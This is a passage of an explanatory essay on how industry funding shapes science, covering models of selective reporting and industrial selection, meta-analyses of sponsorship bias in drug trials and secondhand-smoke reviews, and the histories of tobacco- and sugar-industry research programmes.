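From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. The tobacco industry used it to insist on attention for its side, according to *Merchants of Doubt* (Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, 2010). To test the effect of balance, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policy makers' only source of information. In each round, the journalist reported one result favouring A and one favouring B. The researchers compared this journalist with one who reported two results at random and another who reported everything.

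Balanced reporting never improved the policy makers' beliefs and often made them much less accurate. The beliefs still moved towards the truth, but more slowly. The worked example, with studies of ten trials and e at 0.1, shows why. A typical result favouring B has seven successes, and a typical result favouring A has between three and four. Reporting one of each multiplies the odds on B by about 1.5, while two results picked at random would typically multiply them by about five.

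Unlike the propagandist, the journalist in this model wants to inform people, but the journalist also removes information about how common each kind of result is. A later study, *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, used computer models to examine a wider range of reporting habits. It found that standard journalistic practices can seriously distort what the public believes, and that existing errors in public belief can further distort the reporting.

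### Funding scientists who already agree

A company can also influence the evidence before any study begins, by funding scientists whose methods or views already suit it and then letting them work freely. Holman and Bruner (2017) illustrated this process, called industrial selection, with drugs for irregular heartbeats in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*.

Irregular heartbeats often precede heart attacks, so in the 1970s many cardiologists thought that drugs which suppressed them would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could sometimes make the heartbeat worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic, and judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became more regular. A researcher could measure that within days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and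 cost far more.

Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When the companies organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept to the quicker measure published many papers, wrote textbooks and joined government advisory panels. By the mid-1980s even researchers without company money were using that measure.

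The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large randomised study, then counted deaths and published its first results in 1989. The drugs killed one patient for every 29 treated, according to Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion*. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth's views did not change after he took the companies' money, and many industry-funded researchers helped run the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies had no need to corrupt anyone. A reader could still suspect that money had influenced some researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner also built a model in which this could not happen.

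The model has 20 scientists testing a drug that succeeds 45 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for no treatment. The scientists measure success in slightly different ways, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success by more than a set amount. Scientists occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist, most often one who runs many trials. The company's funding therefore adds results from the methods it favours and makes newcomers more likely to copy them.

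The more the company paid, the fewer scientists ended up choosing the better option. If all the scientists used the same method from the start, the money had no effect, because the company had nothing to choose between. An independent funder made the bias worse when it gave money to the most productive scientists, because the company's money had already made its favourites more productive. The group did significantly better when the independent funder ignored the trials that the company had paid for.

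Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the company in this model knows from the start how each scientist's method will turn out, which no real company does. In their own model, the company starts without this knowledge, funds some of 100 scientists, and learns from the results which ones to fund again. It still disrupted agreement on the truth, and did so more easily when the scientists' methods varied widely. A second funder that chose scientists at random made this harder. They also doubted that an independent funder could reliably identify industry-funded work, since scientists often disclose their funding poorly.

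These results complicate the usual advice that a variety of methods protects science from bias, because a company can exploit that variety. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* (2025) that drug approval rules limit the problem by reducing this variety. If a regulator requires evidence about survival, for example, a company gains much less by funding researchers who measure only heartbeats.

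Companies can select scientists by subject as well as by method. Weatherall and colleagues give the Council's support for Hueper's asbestos research as an example. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, explain how accurate research on another cause can mislead a rational reader. Someone who is sneezing may have a cold or be reacting to pollen, and if they learn that the pollen count is high, they should think a cold less likely, because the pollen already explains the sneezing. Likewise, a reader who knows that lung cancer is increasing and learns that asbestos causes it may reasonably attribute less of the increase to cigarettes. Publishing every asbestos study would not correct this, because the reader needs evidence about cigarettes.

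### What the model leaves out

The policy makers treat the propagandist's results like anyone else's and never ask why they all point the same way. Suppose instead that the reader in the worked example knew that scientists had run 100 small studies and that the propagandist was passing on every one that favoured A. If B were really worse, about 63 of the studies would favour A, so receiving only 17 would be overwhelming evidence for B. The same 17 studies mislead a reader who doesn't know how many studies there were or how the propagandist chose among them.

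Holman and Bruner, in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, had already modelled readers who learn whom to trust. Their example was diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that American doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. By 1954 four randomised trials had found no benefit, but manufacturers kept promoting it, and doctors were still writing about 100,000 prescriptions a year in the 1960s. In the model, a drug company reports exaggerated results for an inferior drug. In one set of runs, doctors who gave every source equal weight almost never settled on the better drug. When doctors could give less weight to sources whose results clashed with their own beliefs, they used the better drug 80 per cent of the time, and larger exaggerations were easier to spot.

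That defence would probably work less well against selective sharing. The company in the hormone model reported numbers that were too good, whereas selectively shared results come from honest scientists. A study with four successes in ten looks ordinary, so the reader would have to notice what was missing. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers could adjust for filtered evidence, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided. *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018), an economic model of the same tactics, likewise assumes that citizens do not know the industry is miscommunicating.

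The model also lets a policy maker count the same result as two pieces of evidence, after hearing it once from a scientist and again from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as a realistic picture of how repetition persuades people. When they ran the model without double counting, they found a similar pattern, but the propagandist was weaker, especially against policy makers who listened to many scientists. In the harder version of the worked example, where B succeeds 55 per cent of the time, a policy maker who ignored repeats would need to hear from about 44 of the 100 scientists instead of 79.

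Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model alone cannot show what happened with tobacco, but they think theirs is realistic enough to describe something that could really occur, not just something conceivable. They also think the history told by Oreskes and Conway gives strong reasons to believe that it did occur. In their view, the industry's strategy was an important cause of the long delay between the medical evidence and changes in regulation and public attitudes.

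The history fits some parts of the model better than others. Biased production resembles what Philip Morris did with its German laboratory, but not the Council's grants, whose recipients could publish what they found. In the model, the propagandist has the least influence when the effect is large and the studies are big. The link between heavy smoking and lung cancer was very strong, so selective sharing should have become less effective as large studies accumulated. The model fits secondhand smoke much better, because its effect on lung cancer risk is small enough that honest studies can miss it by chance.

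## What studies of sponsored research have measured

Models can show how a funder might mislead, but only a count of published studies can show how often findings favour the funder. Researchers call a measured tendency of this kind sponsorship bias. It is a pattern across many studies, so finding it doesn't prove that any one study is wrong or explain how the pattern arose.

### Reviews of secondhand smoke

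By the mid-1990s, dozens of authors had reviewed much the same evidence on secondhand smoke and come to opposite conclusions. To find out why, in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) gathered 106 English-language reviews from 1980 to 1995, using two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. Barnes and Bero classified authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they had evidence that the authors had taken its money or participated in activities it sponsored.

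Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, and industry-affiliated authors wrote 29 of those. When Barnes and Bero analyzed affiliation together with each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, only affiliation predicted a finding of no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

That figure is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that affiliated authors were 88 times as likely to find no harm. If one in eight of the other authors found no harm, their odds of doing so were 1 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives affiliated authors a chance of about 93 per cent. Because the sample was small, the true odds ratio could plausibly lie between 16.4 and 476.5, but even the lowest value would give a chance of about 70 per cent.

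The sample included symposium proceedings, and the tobacco industry had sponsored several of the symposia, which probably raised the number of affiliated authors. The result is therefore good evidence of what the industry added to the literature, but weaker evidence that its money changed anyone's mind. Barnes and Bero could also count only the affiliations they knew about, so they probably missed some, which would have made the gap look smaller.

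### Drug and device trials

Writing a review involves more judgement than running a randomised trial, because the reviewer chooses which studies to trust. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the international medical evidence organisation Cochrane, compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Last updated in 2017, it drew on 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

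| Finding | Papers pooled | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 25 | 1.27 times as often | 1.17–1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 29 | 1.34 times as often | 1.19–1.51 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 4 | 1.37 times as often | 0.64–2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 times as often | 1.05–1.50 |
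| Conclusions agreed with results | 6 | 0.83 times as often | 0.70–0.98 |

If 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would. This bias is much smaller than the one Barnes and Bero found, as one would expect when many of the products work and the trials follow a set form. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The figure for harms comes from four papers and could easily be due to chance.

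The last two rows of the table are the most surprising. Sponsored trials were more often properly blinded, meaning that the people involved did not know who was receiving which treatment. Random assignment, patient follow-up and the reporting of planned outcomes were no worse in sponsored trials. Bero had also found no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methods. But sponsored studies were more likely to have conclusions that their own results did not support.

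### How a well-run study can still favour its sponsor

Cochrane concluded that sponsorship produces a bias that the standard checks on a trial's quality cannot explain. Those checks apply to one finished paper at a time, so they can show whether the researchers answered their question properly, but not why they chose it or how many other studies went unpublished.

A company can choose research questions whose answers are unlikely to hurt it. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40 per cent of the projects concerned lack of exercise as a cause of conditions such as obesity, while 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. Exercise also matters to health, so these figures would be easier to interpret alongside those for publicly funded projects. But the balance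 is what one would expect if the companies preferred to fund research on exercise, and the Council's grants show a similar reluctance to study the funder's product.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues report the same pattern for sugary drinks. Coca-Cola has paid for a great deal of research on the link between inactivity and obesity. Reviews of the evidence on sugar are much more likely to find no clear link to obesity when the soda industry funds the researchers.

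The choice of comparison matters too. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, an overview of clinical trials from 2006 found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind may not show whether a competitor's drug would work better.

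Researchers must also decide what to measure and when. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Twitter (now X), which tested whether notes written by users could slow the spread of misleading posts. The researchers measured how much less people shared a post after a note appeared on it. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes looked more useful than they would have if the researchers had counted all of it.

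The threshold for a finding can make the same kind of difference. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, used a lenient threshold when they tested whether the platform improved people's well-being. A later collaboration on the 2020 US election tested many possible harms and used a stricter threshold to correct for the number of tests. People who stopped using the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 per cent less, a result that would have been significant under the lenient threshold but not the stricter one. Such corrections are good practice because some results will look significant by chance, so a reviewer who read only the election study would have had no reason to object. The bias shows only when someone compares the thresholds used for benefits with those used for harms.

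Finally, the company may decide whether to publish, which makes possible the biased production that Weatherall and colleagues modelled.

### Do companies just fund what works?

Simple counts of successful trials cannot show whether industry funding causes bias, because companies test products they have reason to believe in and their trials should therefore succeed more often. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 68 per cent of which had industry funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 per cent of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Successful trials of important new treatments also attract the most citations, so a high success rate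 in this sample is weak evidence of bias. The researchers said that their results did not necessarily prove bias.

A better test keeps the drugs the same and changes only the funder. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) makes this comparison using 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

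Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective against the same competitor when its maker sponsored the trial than when its maker was not involved. Oostrom also found that companies funded better drugs than governments and universities did, and tested them against weaker competitors. Earlier comparisons had mixed these choices together with the effect of sponsorship, but the 49 per cent figure excludes them.

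The gap was even larger, at 83 per cent, when Oostrom compared only trials that companies had funded. Differences in drug quality can't easily explain this, because two companies' trials can't both be right if each finds that its own company's drug beats the other's.

Most of the effect seems to have come from which trials were published. Oostrom found 163 antidepressant trials registered in advance between 2006 and 2010, but could find results for only 23 per cent. By Oostrom's rough calculation, adding estimates for the missing trials reduced the sponsorship effect by 50 to 90 per cent, depending on how many were assumed to be missing. Observable differences in design, such as dosage and patients' ages, explained only about 4 per cent of the effect, although that figure is very uncertain. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require advance registration.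 Other rules on openness changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

In these psychiatric drug trials, a doctor or psychologist scores how ill the patient seems. Most of the effect came from the antidepressant trials, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Sponsorship may matter less when the outcome is harder to dispute, such as death.

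Evidence from other fields of medicine is less striking. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled studies that compared trials of the same treatment for the same condition, covering 2,725 trials. Overall, they found no significant difference between commercial and other funding. They had also planned in advance to separate studies that looked only at who paid from those that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial. Commercial funding alone made no detectable difference, but trials with a high risk of funder influence exaggerated the benefits by about 12 per cent on average.

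This suggests that a funder's control over a study matters more than its money, though the comparison involved small groups of studies, and Nejstgaard and colleagues asked others to confirm it. For a larger project now under way, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues have assembled data on 4,936 trials. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data, commercially funded trials exaggerated benefits by about 10 per cent. More than a third of all the trials did not report who had funded them.

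Some studies have found the opposite. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, reported larger benefits when industry did not fund them. One possible reason is that overly optimistic animal results can lead a company to waste money on human trials, while a university scientist may need a positive result to publish. In trials of drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder, fully sponsored studies also reported smaller benefits, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, according to *Influence of study characteristics, methodological rigour and publication bias on efficacy*.

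In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues from a case study that researchers should abandon the notion of funding bias and stop stigmatising private research for its origin. The statin and obsessive-compulsive disorder results support part of this argument, since they show that a sponsored study isn't necessarily wrong, or even optimistic. But one case doesn't disprove a bias found on average across thousands of trials. Companies benefit from accurate results when making their own decisions, and bias is more likely when the results are meant to persuade someone else.

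### Beliefs and the critics' own interests

Oostrom's method does not work for the secondhand smoke reviews, because nobody can give the same author two different funders. The tobacco companies may have hired people who already thought secondhand smoke was harmless. To test this, a researcher would have to record scientists' opinions before any payment, then follow them alongside similar scientists who were never paid. Barnes and Bero could not do this because they had only the finished reviews.

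Most of the Council's grantees still believed that smoking was deadly, so funding clearly does not change every researcher's mind. But whether the belief or the payment came first matters less to someone reading the reviews, because industrial selection can add doubt to the literature without changing anyone's mind.

People who study the tobacco industry have interests too. Bero's chapter on the industry acknowledges grants from the American Cancer Society and a Californian research programme on diseases caused by tobacco, and neither funder is neutral about cigarettes. Barnes and Bero guarded against bias by using assessors who had no disclosed conflicts of interest and could not see the authors' names. In the trials Oostrom studied, an academic who only wanted an impressive result would have had no reason to prefer one drug to the other.

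*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues more generally that everyone has beliefs and ambitions, but commercial sponsorship amplifies one set of interests, the sponsor's. This is a good reason not to equate a scientist's opinions with a company's research budget. The argument is less convincing for a charity or campaign that funds many studies, because such a funder can also push them all in one direction. The same tests should apply to the research it funds.

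### Tobacco companies' research today

Tobacco companies still publish many scientific articles. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) found 8,077 articles with at least one author from the industry. The yearly number rose from 158 in 2009 to 575 in 2021. The study also found 3,186 articles since 2008 that acknowledged tobacco funding. China's state tobacco company had funded 37 per cent of these, far more than any other company.

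Chemistry was the most common subject in both groups. Public health made up less than 2 per cent of the subject labels on the funded articles, but it was the leading subject in articles about the industry. Cigarette companies need chemists, and some health journals refuse tobacco-funded work, so the companies' reluctance to fund public health research cannot be the whole explanation. The count also depends on what authors declare.

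Braznell, Laurence and colleagues (2024), in *Keep it a secret*, studied a case in which the declarations were incomplete. A former employee of Philip Morris Japan had leaked 24 documents from 2012 to 2020, including contracts, emails and invoices. The company's parent, Philip Morris International, says it conducts "transparent science" and is moving from cigarettes to newer products. The main one is IQOS, which heats tobacco without burning it. Japan is one of its most important markets.

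The documents show that between 2017 and 2019 Philip Morris Japan paid academics at Kyoto University to study how people stop smoking. The money went through CMIC, a Japanese company that runs clinical research for others. Emails indicate that the academics knew where the money came from, and that Philip Morris staff reviewed the study plan and suggested changes. CMIC reported the work complete in 2018, but Braznell and colleagues could find no publication or public record of it.

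Philip Morris Japan also paid a consulting firm, FTI-Innovations, 3 million yen a month (about £20,000) from 2014 to 2019. The firm, whose director was a professor at the University of Tokyo, introduced the company to influential doctors and scientists, advised it on research and organised academic events where its staff could appear. In 2019 an employee complained to senior managers that the director had urged staff to keep the arrangement secret. Philip Morris International investigated and concluded that nobody had broken its policies.

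A former employee chose these documents, and they cover one country. Braznell and colleagues work in a tobacco control research group and sorted the evidence using a list of known industry tactics, which made them more likely to see those tactics. They could not tell what the Kyoto study found or why it was not published, so it may not have been suppressed, but the contracts and payments are harder to dispute.

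Philip Morris's published trials also have weaknesses that the drug trials mostly lack. Braznell and colleagues cite a systematic review that rated all the company's clinical trials of heated tobacco at high risk of bias. CMIC managed Philip Morris's published trials of IQOS, its heated tobacco product, in Japan. In 2017 Reuters reported that people involved had described urine samples larger than a human could produce and samples taken without signed consent. US regulators relied heavily on the company's research, including studies from Japan, when they allowed it to sell IQOS.

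Two of the Kyoto academics later published a paper on heated tobacco. They declared earlier funding from CMIC but did not mention Philip Morris, so a researcher sorting papers by funder would probably have counted theirs as independent of the tobacco industry.

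## Research paid for by industry and run by others

The trials that Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled suggest that a funder's control over a study matters more than the funding itself, and the same may be true of whole research programmes. Besides paying, a funder may set the agenda, pick the scientists, own the data, decide what to publish and cut next year's budget. The cigarette companies had some of these powers over the Council's grants and more of them over its special projects. Other programmes divided the powers differently, so comparing them may show which powers caused the harm.

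The Council's grantees normally kept their own data, but the Council sometimes wanted control of it. The Framingham Heart Study had followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948 and linked smoking with heart disease. When the US government withdrew its support in the early 1970s, the Council helped pay for the study. It aimed to control the data, the analysis and how results reached the public, according to UCSF (2010), a University of California announcement of research on industry documents. The Council wanted to suggest that illness and death were mainly due to factors such as age or ethnicity. The industry's criticisms confused the question for several years, but Framingham remained one of the main sources of evidence that smoking damages the heart.

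### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit organisation in Boston, funds research on air pollution and health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines set it up in 1980. The Clean Air Act barred manufacturers from using emission controls that created unreasonable health risks, so the agency and the manufacturers needed research that both would trust.

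The agency and the manufacturers have usually split the Institute's core costs about equally, while foundations and other industries sometimes pay for particular projects. The agency's half depends on a budget that Congress sets every year, and the companies can also stop paying. Either sponsor could therefore seriously harm the Institute, but neither could quietly make it more compliant while the other was still paying.

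The sponsors comment on the research plan but do not choose the studies. A Research Committee of outside scientists invites applications and selects the winners. A separate Review Committee, which has no part in choosing studies, examines each finished report and writes a commentary on it. The Institute publishes both, whatever the result. It also publishes reviews of the overall evidence on a subject, which nobody at the Council was clearly responsible for doing.

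A dispute over air pollution in the late 1990s tested these arrangements. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults in six American cities whom they had followed for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, they found a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study using American Cancer Society data also linked fine particles with deaths, and in 1997 the agency relied on both studies when it set a limit on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, and it asked the Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

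The Institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team compared a sample of the records with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations and found a difference of 28 per cent. It also tried other statistical methods and added factors that the original researchers had left out. The link between particles and deaths remained, though it was weaker among better educated people. Sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths in the Cancer Society data, so it was still debatable which pollutant did the harm.

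Engine makers are unlikely to have wanted this result, which the Institute published in July 2000, because engines give off fine particles. The result suited the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency had less reason to welcome a later correction. In 2002, scientists working on another Institute project, a study of daily deaths in American cities, found that a setting in their statistical software had inflated their estimates. The Institute published the corrections in 2003, and the estimated effect of particles on daily deaths fell by about half.

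### A cigarette tax for research

In November 1988 California's voters approved Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a packet and reserved 5 per cent of the new revenue for research on tobacco-related disease. The University of California runs the research programme, and outside scientists score the applications. A 2016 ballot measure raised the tax by another $2 a packet and gave the programme more money. Cigarette companies collect much of the programme's income from their customers but have no say in how the university spends it.

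The programme has paid for research the Council would never have supported, including studies of the tobacco industry, some of them by Bero. It has an agenda too, because the law that created it is based on the premise that tobacco causes disease. But anyone who distrusts its grantees' work on the industry can look up the company documents they cite.

Public control did not secure the programme's funding. In the mid-1990s the governor and legislature tried to spend research money on medical care, and campaigners had to go to court to stop them. The programme's income also falls as people smoke less, though this is less of a problem for a tobacco research programme than for most, because the need for its work falls too.

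*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* recommends a similar arrangement for other industries that harm health. A tax would finance a fund run by an independent body, with rules to prevent companies from influencing the research or claiming credit for it. The rule against claiming credit would have kept cigarette companies from using the Council in their publicity.

### The Center for Indoor Air Research

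Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, and a Swedish tobacco company joined them in 1994. The Center promised objective research on indoor air, including secondhand smoke. In 1992 it removed tobacco smoke from its mission statement, and its research then moved away from the health effects of secondhand smoke.

Like the Council, the Center awarded money in two ways. A Science Advisory Board reviewed one set of projects, and the Center's directors, who were tobacco executives, reviewed the other, known as "special-reviewed" projects. Bero describes a 1996 study, written with Barnes, that compared the two. Between 1989 and 1993 the Center awarded $11.2 million to peer-reviewed projects and $4.0 million to special-reviewed ones. The executives chose the projects that received about 26 per cent of the money, while special projects made up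 only about 5 per cent of the Council's spending.

Seventy per cent of the peer-reviewed projects examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of the special-reviewed projects concerned secondhand smoke, and most of these measured how much smoke people breathed rather than its health effects. Low readings would support the industry's claim that non-smokers took in too little smoke to cause serious harm. Barnes and Bero suggest that the peer-reviewed projects gave the Center credibility while the executives' special-reviewed projects supplied evidence for hearings. The documents do not prove that anyone planned this division, but it is hard to explain as chance.

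Six scientists funded by the Center testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position. Results from two special-reviewed projects went to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) while it was considering a rule on indoor air. Results from a third went to a congressional hearing on banning smoking in aircraft. One Center-funded study concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean in buildings where people smoked moderately. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in that study, though its author disputed this.

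The Center also paid for the 16 Cities Study, published in 1996, in which volunteers wore equipment that measured the smoke they breathed at home and at work. The study concluded that people breathed less smoke at work than at home, and the industry used this to argue against workplace restrictions. In *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, Richard Barnes (not the Barnes who wrote with Bero), Hammond and Glantz (2006) traced the study's origins through company documents and court records. The study's leader, Roger Jenkins, objected to their account. In their reply, *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) said that R.J. Reynolds had started the study to help block an OSHA standard and had kept substantial control of it throughout.

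Barnes and colleagues objected to the analysis on grounds that do not depend on anyone's motives. Jenkins had combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that allowed it, which lowered the average exposure at work. When Barnes and colleagues separated the two, the same data suggested that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and almost eliminate it for most others. The measurements were useful, but the published comparison suited the company.

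The Center also used its remaining powers in other cases. In the early 1990s, Arthur Penn of New York University used its money to expose chickens to tobacco smoke. After he found more plaque in the birds' arteries in some experiments, the Center refused to fund any more of his work. Penn could publish his findings, but he had to look elsewhere for money to continue. The Center also asked a Dutch research organisation to remove 21 pages of analysis from its report on a study of air in aircraft cabins, and the organisation did so.

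Some of the Center's choices would have looked sensible to almost any funder. In a 1997 draft document, it justified funding research on asthma and allergies by pointing out, correctly, that asthma could kill and was becoming more common, especially in inner cities. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* nevertheless treats the asthma projects as an attempt to play down the effect of secondhand smoke on inner-city residents, which would make them distraction research.

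### Philip Morris's later programmes

Two years after the 1998 settlement closed the Center, Philip Morris started its External Research Program. The program funded about 470 projects at some 60 medical schools and cost about $200 million. Outside reviewers and a science advisory board assessed the applications, but an anonymous committee inside the company also reviewed and approved them. Three of the six advisers had worked with the Center, and most of the named reviewers had earlier ties to the tobacco industry.

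Bero reports that Philip Morris's scientific affairs programme considered whether proposed research would enhance the company's credibility when it reviewed applications. Government funders may care about their reputations too, but they rarely judge applications on that basis. Philip Morris closed the External Research Program in autumn 2007, about a year after Kessler barred the companies from re-creating the Center.

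The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World looked more independent. Philip Morris International, by then a separate company, announced it in 2017 and pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years. The Foundation had its own board and staff, and its first president, Derek Yach, had helped to develop the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The WHO still urged governments not to work with the Foundation, and the deans of 17 North American schools of public health said they would not take its money. Their refusal protected the schools' independence, but it also left the Foundation to choose from scientists who were more comfortable with its source of funds.

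Some of those scientists did not disclose their funding source. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, journals retracted papers because of undeclared Foundation grants, including one that analysed 89,756 cases of Covid-19 in Mexico. Legg, Clift and Gilmore's *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023) found that several reviews funded by the Foundation relied on tobacco industry studies without mentioning who had paid for them or how the reviewers had selected them. One review of e-cigarettes and breathing cited studies funded by five tobacco companies or their subsidiaries, and readers could discover this funding only by looking up each study.

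Reviewers of newer tobacco products can hardly avoid industry research. Tobacco Tactics cites a 2022 Cochrane review that found tobacco companies had funded every randomised trial of heated tobacco. This makes it more important for reviewers to state who paid for the evidence. Legg and Gilmore belong to the University of Bath research group that runs Tobacco Tactics, so the two accounts are not independent.

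Philip Morris International later cut its pledge by about half. In 2023 it made a final payment of $122.5 million and ended the arrangement. The next year the Foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would accept no more money from the tobacco industry. After the final payment the company could no longer cut the budget, but the earlier choices of subject and staff were not undone, and the organisation could still spend only what the company had given it.

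### Public programmes that the industry helped to plan

In the late 1960s the US National Cancer Institute decided to look for a less hazardous cigarette. Its Tobacco Working Group began meeting informally in 1968 under Kenneth Endicott, who complained that year about the lack of good proposals on smoking. The group received a formal charter in February 1973. The Institute invited cigarette company scientists to join because it assumed that manufacturers wanted safer cigarettes, knew more about the product than government scientists, and would have to make any cigarette the group recommended.

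These were reasonable grounds for consulting the companies, but they used their membership to oppose projects that threatened them, such as programmes to help people stop smoking. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, which mentions the group for comparison, adds that the companies withheld what they knew about the biological effects of smoke and about how people smoke. How people smoke was crucial because smokers who switch to low-tar cigarettes tend to inhale more deeply or smoke more. Without that information, the group could easily overestimate the benefit of a cigarette that produced less tar in a machine test. Kessler cited the companies' use of the group in her ruling.

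SourceWatch's *NCI Tobacco Working Group* reports that the group tested more than 150 features of cigarettes, mostly by painting smoke residue on mice, and that its members agreed not to publicise any dangers they found until they had reached a conclusion. SourceWatch is a wiki critical of industry, and this entry is unfinished, so the claim about the agreement needs better evidence.

British governments also relied on the companies. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that they took early advice from a committee that included scientists nominated by the industry, and that a later committee depended on the industry's research. *Tobacco Company Efforts* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) describes companies' attempts to influence a 2001 Institute of Medicine report on supposedly less harmful tobacco products, even though the committee that wrote it had excluded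 industry scientists.

The sugar industry influenced a public programme that it did not fund. In 1971 the US National Institute of Dental Research launched the National Caries Program, which was meant to eliminate tooth decay within a decade. Both its scientists and the sugar industry knew that sugar feeds the bacteria that cause decay. The industry's research foundation had said in 1950 that it was looking for ways to control decay other than eating less sugar.

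In October 1969, while the government's steering committee was choosing its priorities, the foundation invited eight of the committee's nine members to join its own expert panel. It left out Robert Fitzgerald, whose work had identified sucrose, or table sugar, as especially harmful to teeth. The foundation then sent the government a report recommending research on a vaccine, on fluoride and on enzymes to break up plaque. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* compared the report line by line with the government's 1971 call for proposals and found that the call had incorporated 78 per cent of the report. Of the 274 lines that set out the government's priorities, 110 copied or closely paraphrased the report.

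The call left out the project the industry had most reason to fear, a standard test for ranking foods by how much decay they cause. The foundation's panel had recommended studying which foods caused decay, but the foundation omitted this from its list of main approaches. Government advisers discussed the test at a workshop in March 1970, and nobody argued against it. The dental institute did not start developing such a test until 1977. By then enzyme mouth rinses had failed in people, and a year later the institute stopped its trials of adding phosphates to food. Fluoride treatments and sealants did work. By 1980 tooth decay in children had fallen by more than 30 per cent, but 64 per cent of children still had it.

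The copied lines prove that the industry's report reached the people writing the call, but they are weaker evidence that it changed their minds. Eight of the government's advisers had sat on the industry's panel, so some of the shared ideas may have been theirs originally. Before either group met that October, the dental institute's scientific director had told the foundation that cutting sugar consumption was not practical as a public health measure. The evidence also comes mainly from the papers of one chemist who advised the foundation, and the researchers who studied them could not interview anyone involved. The sugar industry may have found officials who already agreed with it and made it easier for them to keep agreeing. This would have cost the industry very little, because the government was paying for the research.

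### Which powers did the damage

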